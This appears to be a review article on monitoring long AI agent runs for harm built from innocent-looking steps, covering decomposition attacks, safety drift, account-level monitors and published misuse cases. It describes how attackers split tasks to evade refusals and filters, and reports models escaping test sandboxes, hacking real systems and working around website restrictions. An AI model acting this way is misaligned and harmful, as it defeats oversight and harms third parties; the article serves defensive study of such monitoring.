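# Detecting harm in long AI agent runs whose individual steps look harmless

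## What is a harmful run made of harmless steps?

AI agents sometimes cause harm that no single action accounts for. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an everyday case in which a user tells an agent to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches the company's database for customer records, reads customers' emails, comes across personal details, and saves what it has gathered to a working file. It then sends the summary through an external email service, but the email also contains the raw customer data. A safety check that looked at each action separately would probably have approved all of them, even though together they caused a data leak.

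Nobody in that story meant any harm, but people who do can use the same structure, and AI companies have reported attacks of this kind. Someone who expects an AI to refuse a harmful request can ask for its parts instead, each of which has innocent uses. Whether or not the harm is intended, the evidence is in the sequence of steps, but many safety filters check one step at a time.

### Agents, runs and monitors

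An agent is a language model run in a loop. On each turn, the model reads the conversation so far and then writes text or calls a tool, and the tool's output joins the conversation before the next turn (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*). A tool is anything the model can operate, such as a search engine, a code interpreter or an email account. Each message or tool call is one step. A run, which many papers call a trajectory or a trace, is the full sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results in one agent job. A session is one conversation or job with its own context, which is the text the model can read. One user can have many sessions.

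Runs vary in length. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) draws on 2,518 runs, the longest of which reached 200 steps. Agents took an average of 28 steps on the software repairs of SWE-bench, 33 on the command-line tasks of TerminalBench and 10 on the biology data analyses of BixBench. The study counts a thought, the resulting action and its result as one step, so the number of messages is higher. Everyday use is mostly shorter. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median stretch of uninterrupted work by the company's coding agent, Claude Code, lasted about 45 seconds, though by January 2026 one stretch in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

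AI agents usually have two layers of protection against harmful results. The first is the model's safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. The second is a monitor, a separate system that reads the agent's traffic and flags or blocks what it classifies as harmful. The simplest monitors filter the text going into and out of the model. A stateful monitor keeps evidence from earlier steps, sessions or accounts and uses it to assess later ones. After a flag, the company can stop the run, send it to a human reviewer, or use a fallback, which means passing the request to a less capable model instead of refusing it.

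### Decomposition attacks

A decomposition attack splits a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless. Pramod and colleagues state this formally. Write h for the harmful goal and q₁, …, qₖ for the requests. The requests form a decomposition attack when

q₁ ∪ q₂ ∪ … ∪ qₖ ⊨ h, and qᵢ ⊭ h for every i from 1 to k.

The symbol ⊨ means "is enough to achieve", so the requests together achieve the goal, but none does so alone. In the benchmark's harmful cases, k ranges from three to thirteen, with a median of seven. In direct harm, by contrast, one message is enough, and a monitor needs no context to recognise it.

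They also restate the definition from the monitor's position. Let mₜ be the latest message and τₜ₋₁ everything before it. In a successful attack, P(h | mₜ) is close to 0, while P(h | τₜ₋₁, mₜ) approaches 1. A monitor that reads only the latest message therefore has almost no reason to suspect the harmful goal h, even though the whole run makes it nearly certain.

The second version is more useful because it bases "harmless" on what the reader of a step can see. Although the last email in the customer-feedback run was harmful, it looked harmless in a check that showed it was going to the team but not where its contents had come from.

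The formula assumes a known set of harmful goals, but Pramod and colleagues concede that nobody can write that set out in advance, so in practice a company works from a policy list that is always incomplete. The individual steps are not always harmless, either. In many of their simulated runs, the agent did something concretely harmful, such as obtaining credentials, several requests before the one that completed the goal. Because this gives a defender an earlier chance to act, Pramod and colleagues judge a monitor's timing against a harm window, the stretch of a run from the agent's first harmful commitment to the execution of the harmful goal.

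### Where the pieces can lie

The steps of a harmful task can all be in one run, or they can be spread across several sessions of one account or across several accounts, possibly with different companies. A defender sees less of the task in each successive case.

An agent's operator can show a monitor the complete record of a single run, so the difficulty is finding the lines that matter. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for compressing long runs into a compact body of safety evidence, distinguishes three patterns. Evidence can be sparse, with a few risky steps among many ordinary ones; delayed, with the consequence of an early step appearing only much later; or compositional, with individually safe steps becoming dangerous in a particular order. The customer-feedback run is compositional because reading the emails and sending one were each harmless on their own.

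The company that supplies the model does not always have the complete record of a run, though, even when the customer operating the agent does. Many customers build their own agents and reach the model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it had no reliable way to group independent API requests into sessions, so it studied that traffic one tool call at a time. In Claude Code, its own product, it could follow workflows from start to finish.

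When the pieces are spread across several sessions of one account, each session starts with a fresh context, so a monitor that reads only the current session misses the earlier pieces. The provider still has them if it keeps the history and can link it to one user. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) makes this assumption explicit. Its defender tracks a user's queries under a stable account or identifier and blocks the user once the accumulated evidence points to misuse. The paper acknowledges that this tracking fails when one person uses several accounts, although opening accounts has its own costs and may produce anomalies that the provider can detect.

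*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) addresses that harder case, which it calls a distributed agent attack. The subtasks run in separate contexts under different user accounts, and each transcript looks benign because only the aggregate is harmful. If all the accounts are with one provider, that provider has every transcript, but it can't link them by account name and has to infer from their content which ones, out of many thousands, belong together. Pramod and colleagues point out that if a coordinating agent hands out the subtasks, its own run contains all of them. But a monitor can see only the runs that the deployer controls, and the coordinator may be running somewhere else.

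When several companies are involved, none of them may hold the full set of steps. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), threat activity seldom stays on one platform, and the people behind it may use different AI models at different points. An earlier report in the same series, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), describes how OpenAI connected an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed to an actor whose activity OpenAI had disrupted the year before. OpenAI credited Anthropic's public reporting with making the connection possible.

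### Splitting on purpose and drifting into harm

Dhodapkar and Pishori call the customer-feedback case safety drift, meaning that every action passes as safe in its immediate context but the run as a whole breaks a safety rule. In that case, the user made a reasonable request and the agent chose the steps. In a decomposition attack, the user deliberately chooses steps that look innocent. In prompt injection, which has its own research literature, an outsider plants an instruction in something the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. The outcomes may look alike to an observer. *AgentHazard* (2026), a set of tests for agents that operate computers, records the type of harm separately from the strategy that led to it, because different strategies can produce the same harm and one strategy can produce many kinds.

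How often agents drift seems to depend heavily on the task. Dhodapkar and Pishori ran Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, 357 times on 40 office and technical tasks in a simulated environment. By their labels, the agent ended in a violation in all 100 runs that involved research and communication and in 80 of 100 that involved data handling, but in only 4% of system administration runs and 3% of debugging runs. The tasks contained deliberate opportunities for drift, so these figures don't estimate how often real agents leak data. The labels were also based mainly on which tools and files the agent had used, without checking what it sent, so an agent that had carefully removed the personal details could still count as a violator. The differences between categories are more believable than the rates themselves, because an agent that handles sensitive material and also writes to outsiders has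 the means to leak it, which an agent repairing a failing test usually lacks.

A deliberately harmful run is easier to define than to distinguish from an accidentally harmful or innocent one. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that a meaningful share of threat activity falls into a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocuous or abusive depending on context, such as translating a text, modifying code or creating a website. Its investigators therefore look at patterns of behaviour rather than isolated interactions. Dual-use laboratory research is similarly ambiguous, because its methods or results can be used for both beneficial and harmful ends.

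### Origins of the idea

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) described "mosaic prompts", in which a user asks for permissible pieces in separate conversations and combines them into something impermissible. They saw no way for a filter to prevent this without severely restricting the model, and argued for treating it as a computer-security problem, with access controls and user monitoring.

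Two papers from the summer of 2024 tested the idea experimentally. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) distinguished the security adversary, who tries to force a forbidden output from a model, from the inferential adversary, who wants to learn something forbidden, whether or not any single answer is forbidden. They measured how far a model's answers shift the adversary's belief in the correct answer to a forbidden question. If the adversary gave that answer probability p₀ beforehand and p₁ afterwards, the leakage is p₁ × log(p₁/p₀). With natural logarithms, a move from 10% to 90% counts as about 2.0, and a move from 0.1% to 0.9% as about 0.02, although both are ninefold increases. A defence can guarantee safety in this sense only by capping the expected leakage. They proved that any such cap makes the model less useful, including to honest users, because the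 same information serves them and the adversary.

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) challenges the assumption that a developer can establish safety by testing one model at a time. The researchers paired capable models that refuse harmful requests with weak models that accept them but do the work badly. On one harmful coding task, the pair with the largest gain succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model alone exceeded about 3%. The capable model produced nothing malicious, so its developer would have seen only the harmless part of the work. The weak model may run unmonitored on the adversary's own machine.

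Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues credit these two papers with introducing decomposition attacks but question their test material. They found that two well-guarded Claude models answered more than 99.9% of the questions in the collection that *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* drew on, so an adversary would rarely need to split them. They make a similar objection to the coding tasks, although the older Claude models that Jones and colleagues tested nearly always refused those. The 2024 experiments are good evidence that splitting can work, but weaker evidence of how much it helps against a model that would otherwise refuse.

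### How to score a monitor

Recall is the share of harmful cases that a monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, and the base rate is the share of cases in the traffic that are harmful. The invented counts below show how one monitor would perform on a balanced test set and on live traffic where misuse is rare.

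| | Test set | Live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs | 1,000 | 100 |
| Harmful runs flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Harmless runs | 1,000 | 99,900 |
| Harmless runs flagged | 10 | 999 |
| Base rate | 50% | 0.1% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 1% |
| Precision | 98.9% (900 of 910) | 8.3% (90 of 1,089) |

The monitor has the same recall and false positive rate in both columns, yet on live traffic eleven out of twelve flags are false alarms. With recall r, false positive rate f and base rate b, precision equals rb / (rb + f(1 − b)). For half of the flags on the live traffic to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, or one harmless run in 1,100. Pramod and colleagues leave precision-based scores out of their evaluation because a benchmark contains far more misuse than real traffic does. They instead report recall at a false positive rate below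 10%, which is a generous limit, since a rate of 10% would mean 9,990 false alarms on the live traffic in the table.

Most monitors produce a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which a score becomes a flag. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. AUC summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful run above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If two harmful runs score 9 and 6 and three harmless runs score 7, 3 and 2, the harmful run scores higher in five of the six pairs, and the AUC is 0.83. AUC does not depend on the base rate, so a monitor with an AUC of 0.95 can still produce mostly false alarms when harmful runs are rare.

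All of these rates also need to be stated as per run or per step. If a monitor judges every step with a 1% false positive rate and its errors are independent, it has a 28% chance of falsely flagging a harmless run of 33 steps at least once, and an 87% chance for one of 200 steps. A 1% rate per run would keep that chance at 1%. Real errors probably cluster, which would lower the 28% and 87% figures, but longer harmless runs would still be more likely to set off an alarm.

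## Has this happened outside the laboratory?

Since early 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers at Cisco Talos have published cases in which people used AI models for espionage, fraud, propaganda and weapons projects through requests that often looked ordinary individually. The companies usually describe who was responsible and what they were trying to do. They say less about how they detected the activity, and they seldom give enough dates to show how long detection took.

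### Hacking and malware

The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code to target roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. People chose the targets and approved the main escalations, while Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. The group's software divided each attack into technical tasks for separate Claude agents, and each task looked legitimate on its own.

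Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude, but this included sessions spanning several days and, at the campaign's peak, thousands of requests made faster than any human could have managed. Anthropic attributes the detection to the "sustained nature of the attack", which suggests that the pattern over time mattered more than any one request. It does not identify the signal or say whether anyone had to connect separate sessions before noticing the campaign. Investigators then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as they found them. Anthropic gives no start date, so we don't know how long detection took, but the group had enough time to break in and extract data.

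OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a less automated case, in which a Russian-speaking operator used several ChatGPT accounts to develop malware for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency. The model refused openly malicious requests but supplied pieces of code that were not inherently malicious, which the operator probably assembled elsewhere. OpenAI saw the same code recur across conversations, which looked like sustained development. It also had evidence from Telegram, where people connected with the accounts posted about their activities. OpenAI could not verify what happened to the malware, and it found no evidence that ChatGPT had given the group abilities unavailable from public sources.

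Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, an Iranian actor used free accounts in 16 one-person organisations to build spyware and phishing pages aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten direct requests that were overtly malicious. Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the actor spread the work over later, smaller sessions, but the report gives no refusal rate for those sessions, so the size of the difference is unknown. The report also doesn't explain how Anthropic found the accounts.

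The evidence above comes from the companies whose models the attackers used. Cisco Talos instead used AI chat logs that hackers had accidentally left exposed online, as Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reported. The logs came from several companies' products, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026, found that dividing risky work among sessions and files was an effective way to get past the models' safeguards. Its main example is Hephaestus, an attack framework with more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which had the full objective. It ran campaigns over several months and compromised a series of targets, mainly in Southeast Asia. Talos found little or no sign of objection in the models' responses.

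*Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) presents task splitting as the headline finding. But Talos itself lists it among several methods, some much simpler, and does not count how often attackers used each.

In one of the logs, a person who seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions asked a model to build a tool for overloading websites with traffic. The model started to object once the purpose became clear and kept objecting, but it had already supplied the basic tool. The log doesn't show whether a separate monitor would have been faster, because records on an attacker's computer include the model's refusals but would not normally include a flag that the AI company had raised without telling the user.

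### Fraud, propaganda and weapons projects

Most of the requests in OpenAI's cases of fraudulent job applications are ones that honest job-seekers make every day. OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (February 2025) describes people who used ChatGPT to write résumés and cover letters for invented applicants, create false referees and answer interview questions. After apparently being hired, they used it to do the job and to make excuses for avoiding video calls. The activity resembled publicly reported schemes that channel wages to North Korea, although OpenAI could not determine where the people were. A résumé or a reference is unremarkable by itself, but the fraud becomes much clearer when the same group is writing both the application and the reference that supports it.

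OpenAI banned dozens of accounts but saw only a small part of the activity. Its second report titled *Deceptive Employment Scheme*, published in June 2025, distinguished core operators, who were trying to automate résumé writing and recruit helpers, from apparent contractors, who completed applications and asked about their pay. OpenAI could not assess how often the schemes succeeded, but it concluded that the operators had exposed more of their workflow by using AI at every step. Neither report explains how OpenAI first noticed the activity.

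Four of the cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 also involved work that looked ordinary in small pieces:

| Who acted | What one request or session showed | How Anthropic noticed | How far the project had gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cell in northern Yemen developing guided rockets and missiles | Engineering work that did not reveal the full purpose | Internal investigation into suspected weapons development | The cell had test-fired a rocket, apparently without success |
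| Russian freelancers developing an autonomous attack-drone swarm | Part of a larger software project | Internal investigation into suspected weapons development | They had loaded software onto real circuit boards |
| A Moscow procurement manager buying goods with military uses | Requests for quotes, tender documents and supplier searches | Not disclosed | At least one order had reportedly shipped |
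| A Chinese app studio using AI personas on dating apps that it advertised as human | An ordinary role-play conversation | Not disclosed | The personas had talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks |

A defender would have needed different evidence to detect each of these cases. The procurement manager's requests were mundane, but the manager also had Claude write briefings that openly described how to get around European trade controls. Anyone who read the account's whole history would have found something close to a confession. Account histories were less informative about the drone developers, because eight of the nine accounts that Anthropic linked to them contained only ordinary freelance work.

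Even a complete conversation would not have revealed the harm in most of the dating-app exchanges. Anthropic found that neither the deception nor the way the studio made money was visible within any exchange. The evidence was in the scale and organisation of the traffic, with more than 4,700 personas sending about 2.4 million messages in two weeks. Claude identified the harm in its reasoning in a few of the sampled exchanges, but stayed in character.

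The Yemen case shows how late discovery can limit what a ban achieves. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests but not all, and within hours of the failed test the cell was using Claude to work out what had gone wrong. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the cell had built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude, so it lost access to the model but kept some of what Claude had helped it make.

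Cisco Talos found a smaller example, in which an operator was using AI to build a bulk-mail system for tens of millions of addresses. The model first warned that the plan was close to phishing, then accepted an unverified explanation and withdrew its objection. According to Talos, the operator's own descriptions of the mailing lists elsewhere in the record contradicted that explanation.

In several propaganda cases, the first clue came from outside the AI company. Anthropic found a Russian operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from investigators at All Eyes on Wagner, and a Kenyan one after a tip from OpenAI. Anthropic noticed signs of another network when its supposedly independent news sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. A single rewritten article would have been weak evidence, because people routinely use language models to rewrite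 text.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes Russian and Iranian campaigns that hid behind invented journalists and a fake think tank. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported that the Russian operatives recruited people in Latin America to do research for the think tank. OpenAI believes these employees did the work in good faith, without knowing who was behind it. If someone in that position used an AI model, a monitor would find no harmful intent in their sessions.

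### Biological research

The September 2026 report also contains five biological cases. Anthropic believes no private company had previously published evidence of its platform's potential misuse for biological weapons. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and does not claim that the scientists intended harm. All five cases involved people who had evaded the restrictions on using Claude from certain countries.

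The largest of these investigations began in May 2026, when an ordinary content filter blocked a request for help with a grant application about chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes severe pain and fever. The application proposed gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property, on the virus's ability to spread and escape immunity. Anthropic investigated further because the researchers appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute. It found a platform that was covertly giving dozens of life scientists access to AI models.

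The filter worked as intended on the original request, but that request alone could not have revealed the platform. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May, and the operator regained access within days. The platform later sent biology requests to other companies' more permissive models, where Anthropic could not see them. Claude also helped edit later material from the chikungunya project, which led Anthropic to infer that the research had gone beyond a funding proposal.

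Another researcher planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals over several weeks and thousands of messages. Anthropic's filters confined this work to some of its weakest models, and the company judged their help to be mainly clerical. It found the researcher in May 2026, when the plan still seemed to be at a very early stage, but it does not say how it did so.

Account-level evidence was more prominent in the remaining cases. One account was a reseller's relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer had Claude Opus 5 draft a whole grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The filter allowed it because the research was dual-use and focused on weakening a virus. Anthropic traced the operator's logins to infrastructure that a banned group of accounts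 had also used. Account history normally helps a defender connect one person's requests, but this account's history combined requests from unrelated customers.

The other two researchers were studying venoms and toxins under state-supported programmes with largely medical aims. The filter let most of their work through by design, because it is meant to stop novices from getting help with known biological weapons. Anthropic banned both researchers in May 2026 for breaking its regional rules, not for the content of their research. One of them had asked Claude to keep the identities of a toxin and a viral protein vague in progress reports. Scientists have innocent reasons for protecting unpublished work, so the request means little by itself, but it is more noteworthy alongside the rest of the project.

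These bans are therefore good evidence that account data can expose people who break access rules, but much weaker evidence that it can identify dangerous science. The New York Times headline *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* is stronger than the cases support, because Anthropic did not establish that anyone was trying to make a weapon, and its filter let most or all of the work through in at least three of the five cases.

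Intent may be hard to establish even with the full record. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme. Most of its thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive research because nobody had told them the programme's overall goal.

### Harm without a malicious user

AI agents have also attacked real systems without anyone asking them to. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during a security evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Cisco Talos notes that OpenAI had deliberately relaxed the models' safeguards for the evaluation, and that the models found and combined real vulnerabilities to pursue their objective.

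Anthropic described similar failures in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In four incidents, Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

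Attack commands are normal in a security test, so a monitor reading just one would have had little reason for alarm. The important facts were which system the command would reach and what the agent had already learned about it. Someone reading the whole run could have compared the claim in the instructions with the growing evidence against it.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes less dramatic cases, in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anyone who had not seen the restriction might have mistaken the action that followed for normal use of the website.

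### What the published cases leave out

The published cases show that people split misuse into harmless-looking parts and that this sometimes works, but they can't show whether it is common. Companies choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says its September 2026 examples "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. No company has published the share of misuse that is split this way.

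Published reports also leave out undetected cases, which probably makes detection look easier than it is. Many of the published cases contain a giveaway, such as a candid briefing, a tip from another organisation or a login from a known network. A user who divided a project carefully and left no such trace would be less likely to appear in a company's report.

Cisco Talos's logs were not selected by the AI companies, but they are still a skewed sample because they come from people careless enough to leave them exposed. Some of those people may not have been criminals. Talos could not always tell whether someone was testing a client's security or only claiming to, and one of the most productive users in the logs appeared to be a legitimate researcher following the rules of a programme that pays for reported vulnerabilities.

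The reports also contain almost no information about false alarms. They describe the accounts that companies banned, but not the ones that investigators examined and cleared. The closest thing to a count of all cases examined comes from a 30-day sweep in which Anthropic looked at activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, even though the sweep covered only users whose affiliations Anthropic already considered suspicious.

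## Why do filters that read one request miss it, and does an account's history help?

Someone who asks an AI agent to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers. Anthropic gives this as an example of behaviour that looks harmless in one interaction but can add up to harm. The tester and the fraudster can send identical requests and differ only in the rest of their projects, so even a very good filter can't tell them apart by reading one request.

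Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a test around this limit in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. They took 91 tasks that language models refuse, identified the 365 pieces of functionality that the tasks require, and collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. They could then compare how often a defence blocks an attacker's request with how often it blocks an honest request for the same thing. If the two rates are equal, the defence isn't distinguishing attackers' requests from honest ones.

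Refusing requests at random stops some attacks, because an attacker who is missing one piece can't finish. A filter that refused a random 10% of these requests would interrupt about half of all seven-part attacks, but it would also refuse one in ten of the honest requests for the same pieces. Sun and colleagues allow a defence to refuse at most 1% of those honest requests. At that rate, random refusal would interrupt only about 7% of seven-part attacks, and fewer if the attackers asked again after a refusal.

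In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov and colleagues calculated how much usefulness is lost when a filter blocks answers at random. The filter returns the model's answer with probability t and otherwise returns nothing, with t low enough to keep the expected leakage under a limit. The model's usefulness to honest users then falls to the same fraction t. If each answer can leak up to ε, then k answers can leak up to kε, plus a term for any dependence between them. So if one answer would already reach the limit, the filter has to respond at most a tenth as often to guarantee that ten answers together stay within it.

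### How weak evidence adds up

Most requests are not perfectly ambiguous. Some are slightly more common in harmful projects than in harmless ones, and a monitor that keeps a history can combine these small differences. Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic:

odds of harm after n steps = odds of harm beforehand × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

Here Lᵢ is the probability of step i under a harmful plan divided by its probability under a harmless one. If the step is equally likely under both, Lᵢ is 1 and the odds don't change.

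Suppose that one project in 100,000 is harmful and that every step is twice as likely under a harmful plan as under a harmless one. The odds of harm start at 1 to 99,999 and double with each step. One step raises the probability of harm from 0.001% to 0.002%, which is too low to justify action. After ten steps the odds are 1,024 to 99,999, or about 1%. After twenty they are 1,048,576 to 99,999, or about 91%.

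The result depends heavily on both assumptions. If each step were 1.5 times as likely under a harmful plan instead of twice as likely, twenty steps would give a probability of about 3%. If one project in ten million were harmful, twenty doublings would give about 9%. Nobody outside the AI companies knows either number for real traffic, and the companies may not know them.

The multiplication also assumes that, once we know whether the plan is harmful, seeing one step doesn't help us predict the next. But real steps are related. A student who asks one question about a virus will probably ask several more, so the tenth question adds little evidence beyond the first. If only one step in four brought new evidence, twenty steps would multiply the odds of harm by 32 instead of by a million, and the probability of harm would be about 0.03%.

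Dependence between steps can also strengthen the evidence, as it did with the paired applications and references in the job-application frauds OpenAI reported. A correct calculation would therefore use the probability of each step given everything before it, under both kinds of plan. No one has a table of those probabilities for agent work, so people who build monitors usually ask a language model to make the judgement.

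### The covert-misuse benchmark

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues compared monitors that judge single requests with ones that judge an account's history. They first needed questions that a weak model without safeguards could not answer, that a well-guarded strong model would refuse, and that a strong model without safeguards could answer. Otherwise an attacker would have no reason to split a question across several requests, or would gain nothing by doing so.

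The researchers started from WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to rewrite the questions to be more harmful. They kept a question only if GPT-4.1 and two other strong models agreed on the answer, a Claude model refused it, and weaker models got it wrong in at least four out of five attempts. The strong models agreed on 4,042 questions, Claude refused 1,227 of those, and 50 biology questions passed every filter. The researchers also produced 15 cybersecurity questions. The paper gives the size of the starting pool as 4,800 in the main text and 7,500 in the appendix, but on either count at most about 1% of the candidates passed.

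Agreement between models is only a proxy for correctness, since models can share a mistake. But there is some evidence that the questions test real knowledge. Across ten models, scores on the new biology questions had a rank correlation of 0.94 with general biology ability, compared with 0.11 for WMDP's biology questions.

The benchmark measures what an attacker gains from the strong model as misuse uplift:

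Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

For a set of harmful tasks T, r_attack is the share that the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and r_weak is the share that the weak model completes when asked directly. Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen3-235B are both models whose weights anyone can download. Llama answered 34% of the biology questions alone and 71% with help from GPT-5, an uplift of 37 percentage points. Qwen scored 73% with or without help, so its uplift was zero.

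Uplift therefore depends on the attacker's own model as well as on the guarded one. It can also count refusals as ignorance, since Llama scored low partly because it refused some questions. As downloadable models improve, fixed questions like these become a weaker test, because a monitor prevents little harm by blocking help that the attacker doesn't need.

### Judging one request at a time

For the detection test, the researchers split the new questions and the original WMDP questions into smaller requests. They labelled pieces of the new questions harmful, because guarded models refused those questions, and pieces of the WMDP questions harmless, because the models nearly always answered them. The filter had to tell which set a single request came from. The researchers ran the same test on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to answer something it would normally refuse.

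Llama Guard, a small safety classifier from Meta, had an AUC of 0.60 on split requests and 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training it on a fifth of the harmful and harmless prompts raised these scores to 0.76 and 0.89. This training gave the defender advance knowledge of which model the attacker used and which subject the questions covered, so a real service might not reach 0.76.

These scores show that split requests differ only slightly from harmless ones. We can roughly apply the Bayes calculation to an AUC by assuming that harmful and harmless scores follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUC of 0.76, a typical harmful request would then multiply the odds of harm by about 1.65. If one project in 100,000 is harmful, it would take about 23 independent requests of this kind to reach even odds, or about 180 with an AUC of 0.60. The harmful cases in the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues have a median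 of seven requests, so adding up separate scores would usually be too slow, and the monitor needs to recognise how the requests fit together.

### Keeping the most suspicious requests

Brown and colleagues gave the monitor a buffer, a short list of the highest-scoring requests from all of one account's sessions. When a new request arrives, a judge model reads the list, from most to least suspicious, and classifies the user as harmful or not. The service refuses later requests from users classified as harmful.

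A simpler monitor would read only the account's latest requests. The researchers assumed that a judge could read about thirty at a time, so it would soon stop seeing older evidence. The buffer keeps that evidence if harmful requests tend to score higher than harmless ones. It also needs less computation, because its contents change less often and the judge can reuse more of its earlier results.

The test used simulated users with between 10 and 400 past requests. With Llama-3-70B, a general-purpose model with 70 billion parameters, as the judge, the buffer raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. With the specially trained Llama Guard, which has 8 billion parameters, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Llama Guard was better at judging single requests, probably because its training had taught it to recognize suspicious ones, but Llama-3-70B was better at using several requests together. Current models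 are much stronger than Llama-3-70B, so a buffer may now achieve an AUC above 0.86.

Rare harmful requests are harder to find with either method. The figures below are for a threshold that catches 90% of harmful cases.

| Harmful share of requests | Precision when judging each request | Precision when judging the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
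| 1 in 4,000 | under 0.1% | 17.4% |

When the filter reads each request alone, precision falls almost as fast as the harmful share. At 99% recall, precision nearly equals that share, so the filter does little better than flagging everything. With the buffer, precision falls much less in these figures, but more than four in five flags are still wrong. In the reported tests, adding harmless requests also raised false alarms for every classifier, including those with a buffer. One likely reason is that the longer an honest user's history is, the more likely it is to include a request that looks bad out of context, and the buffer selects exactly those requests.

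The two precision columns are not directly comparable, because one method classifies requests and the other classifies users. The buffer's precision also depends on how many of the simulated users were harmful, so it would be lower on a service where hardly any users are harmful. The "false positive rate" that the paper prints next to each precision figure is actually the share of flags that were wrong.

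The benchmark is better evidence that history helps than of how well a monitor would work on a real research agent. Its questions are multiple-choice, whereas an agent uses tools and produces files and results that a monitor could inspect. The labels come from refusals, which show that a model was cautious but not that an answer would have been dangerous. Even the "harmless" requests came from questions about hazardous knowledge, so the benchmark doesn't measure false alarms among ordinary users or working biologists well. The researchers built each history by sampling requests, so the harmful ones may not have belonged to a single project, and a judge could do well by noticing several suspicious requests without working out what they were for.

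### Tests with newer judges

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) made a similar comparison with a newer judge, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 336 scenarios. When the judge read each session separately, it caught 44.6% of the harmful scenarios. When it read a user's 20 most suspicious messages together, it caught 72.0%, and precision fell only from 96.2% to 94.5%.

The paper's method, Magnet, keeps an inventory of what a user has obtained instead of a list of suspicious messages. Experts first write down the components that each kind of attack requires. After every session, a model reads the AI's outputs and marks the components they supplied. If an attack needs four components and three sessions supplied A, then B, then A again, the inventory holds two of the four. The system flags the user once the inventory contains a chosen fraction of the components for any attack.

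Magnet caught 75.0% of the harmful scenarios, about five more than the list of 20 messages caught, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It also keeps repeated messages from crowding out other evidence and lets a human reviewer see which components led to a flag. But it can only recognise attacks that experts have already described, and the test covered two kinds of harm.

Like a single request, an account's inventory can be ambiguous, because a security tester with a client's permission may need the same components as a criminal. The harmless scenarios in this test came from public ChatGPT conversations and failed attacks, not from specialists whose legitimate work resembles an attack, so precision would probably be lower for those specialists.

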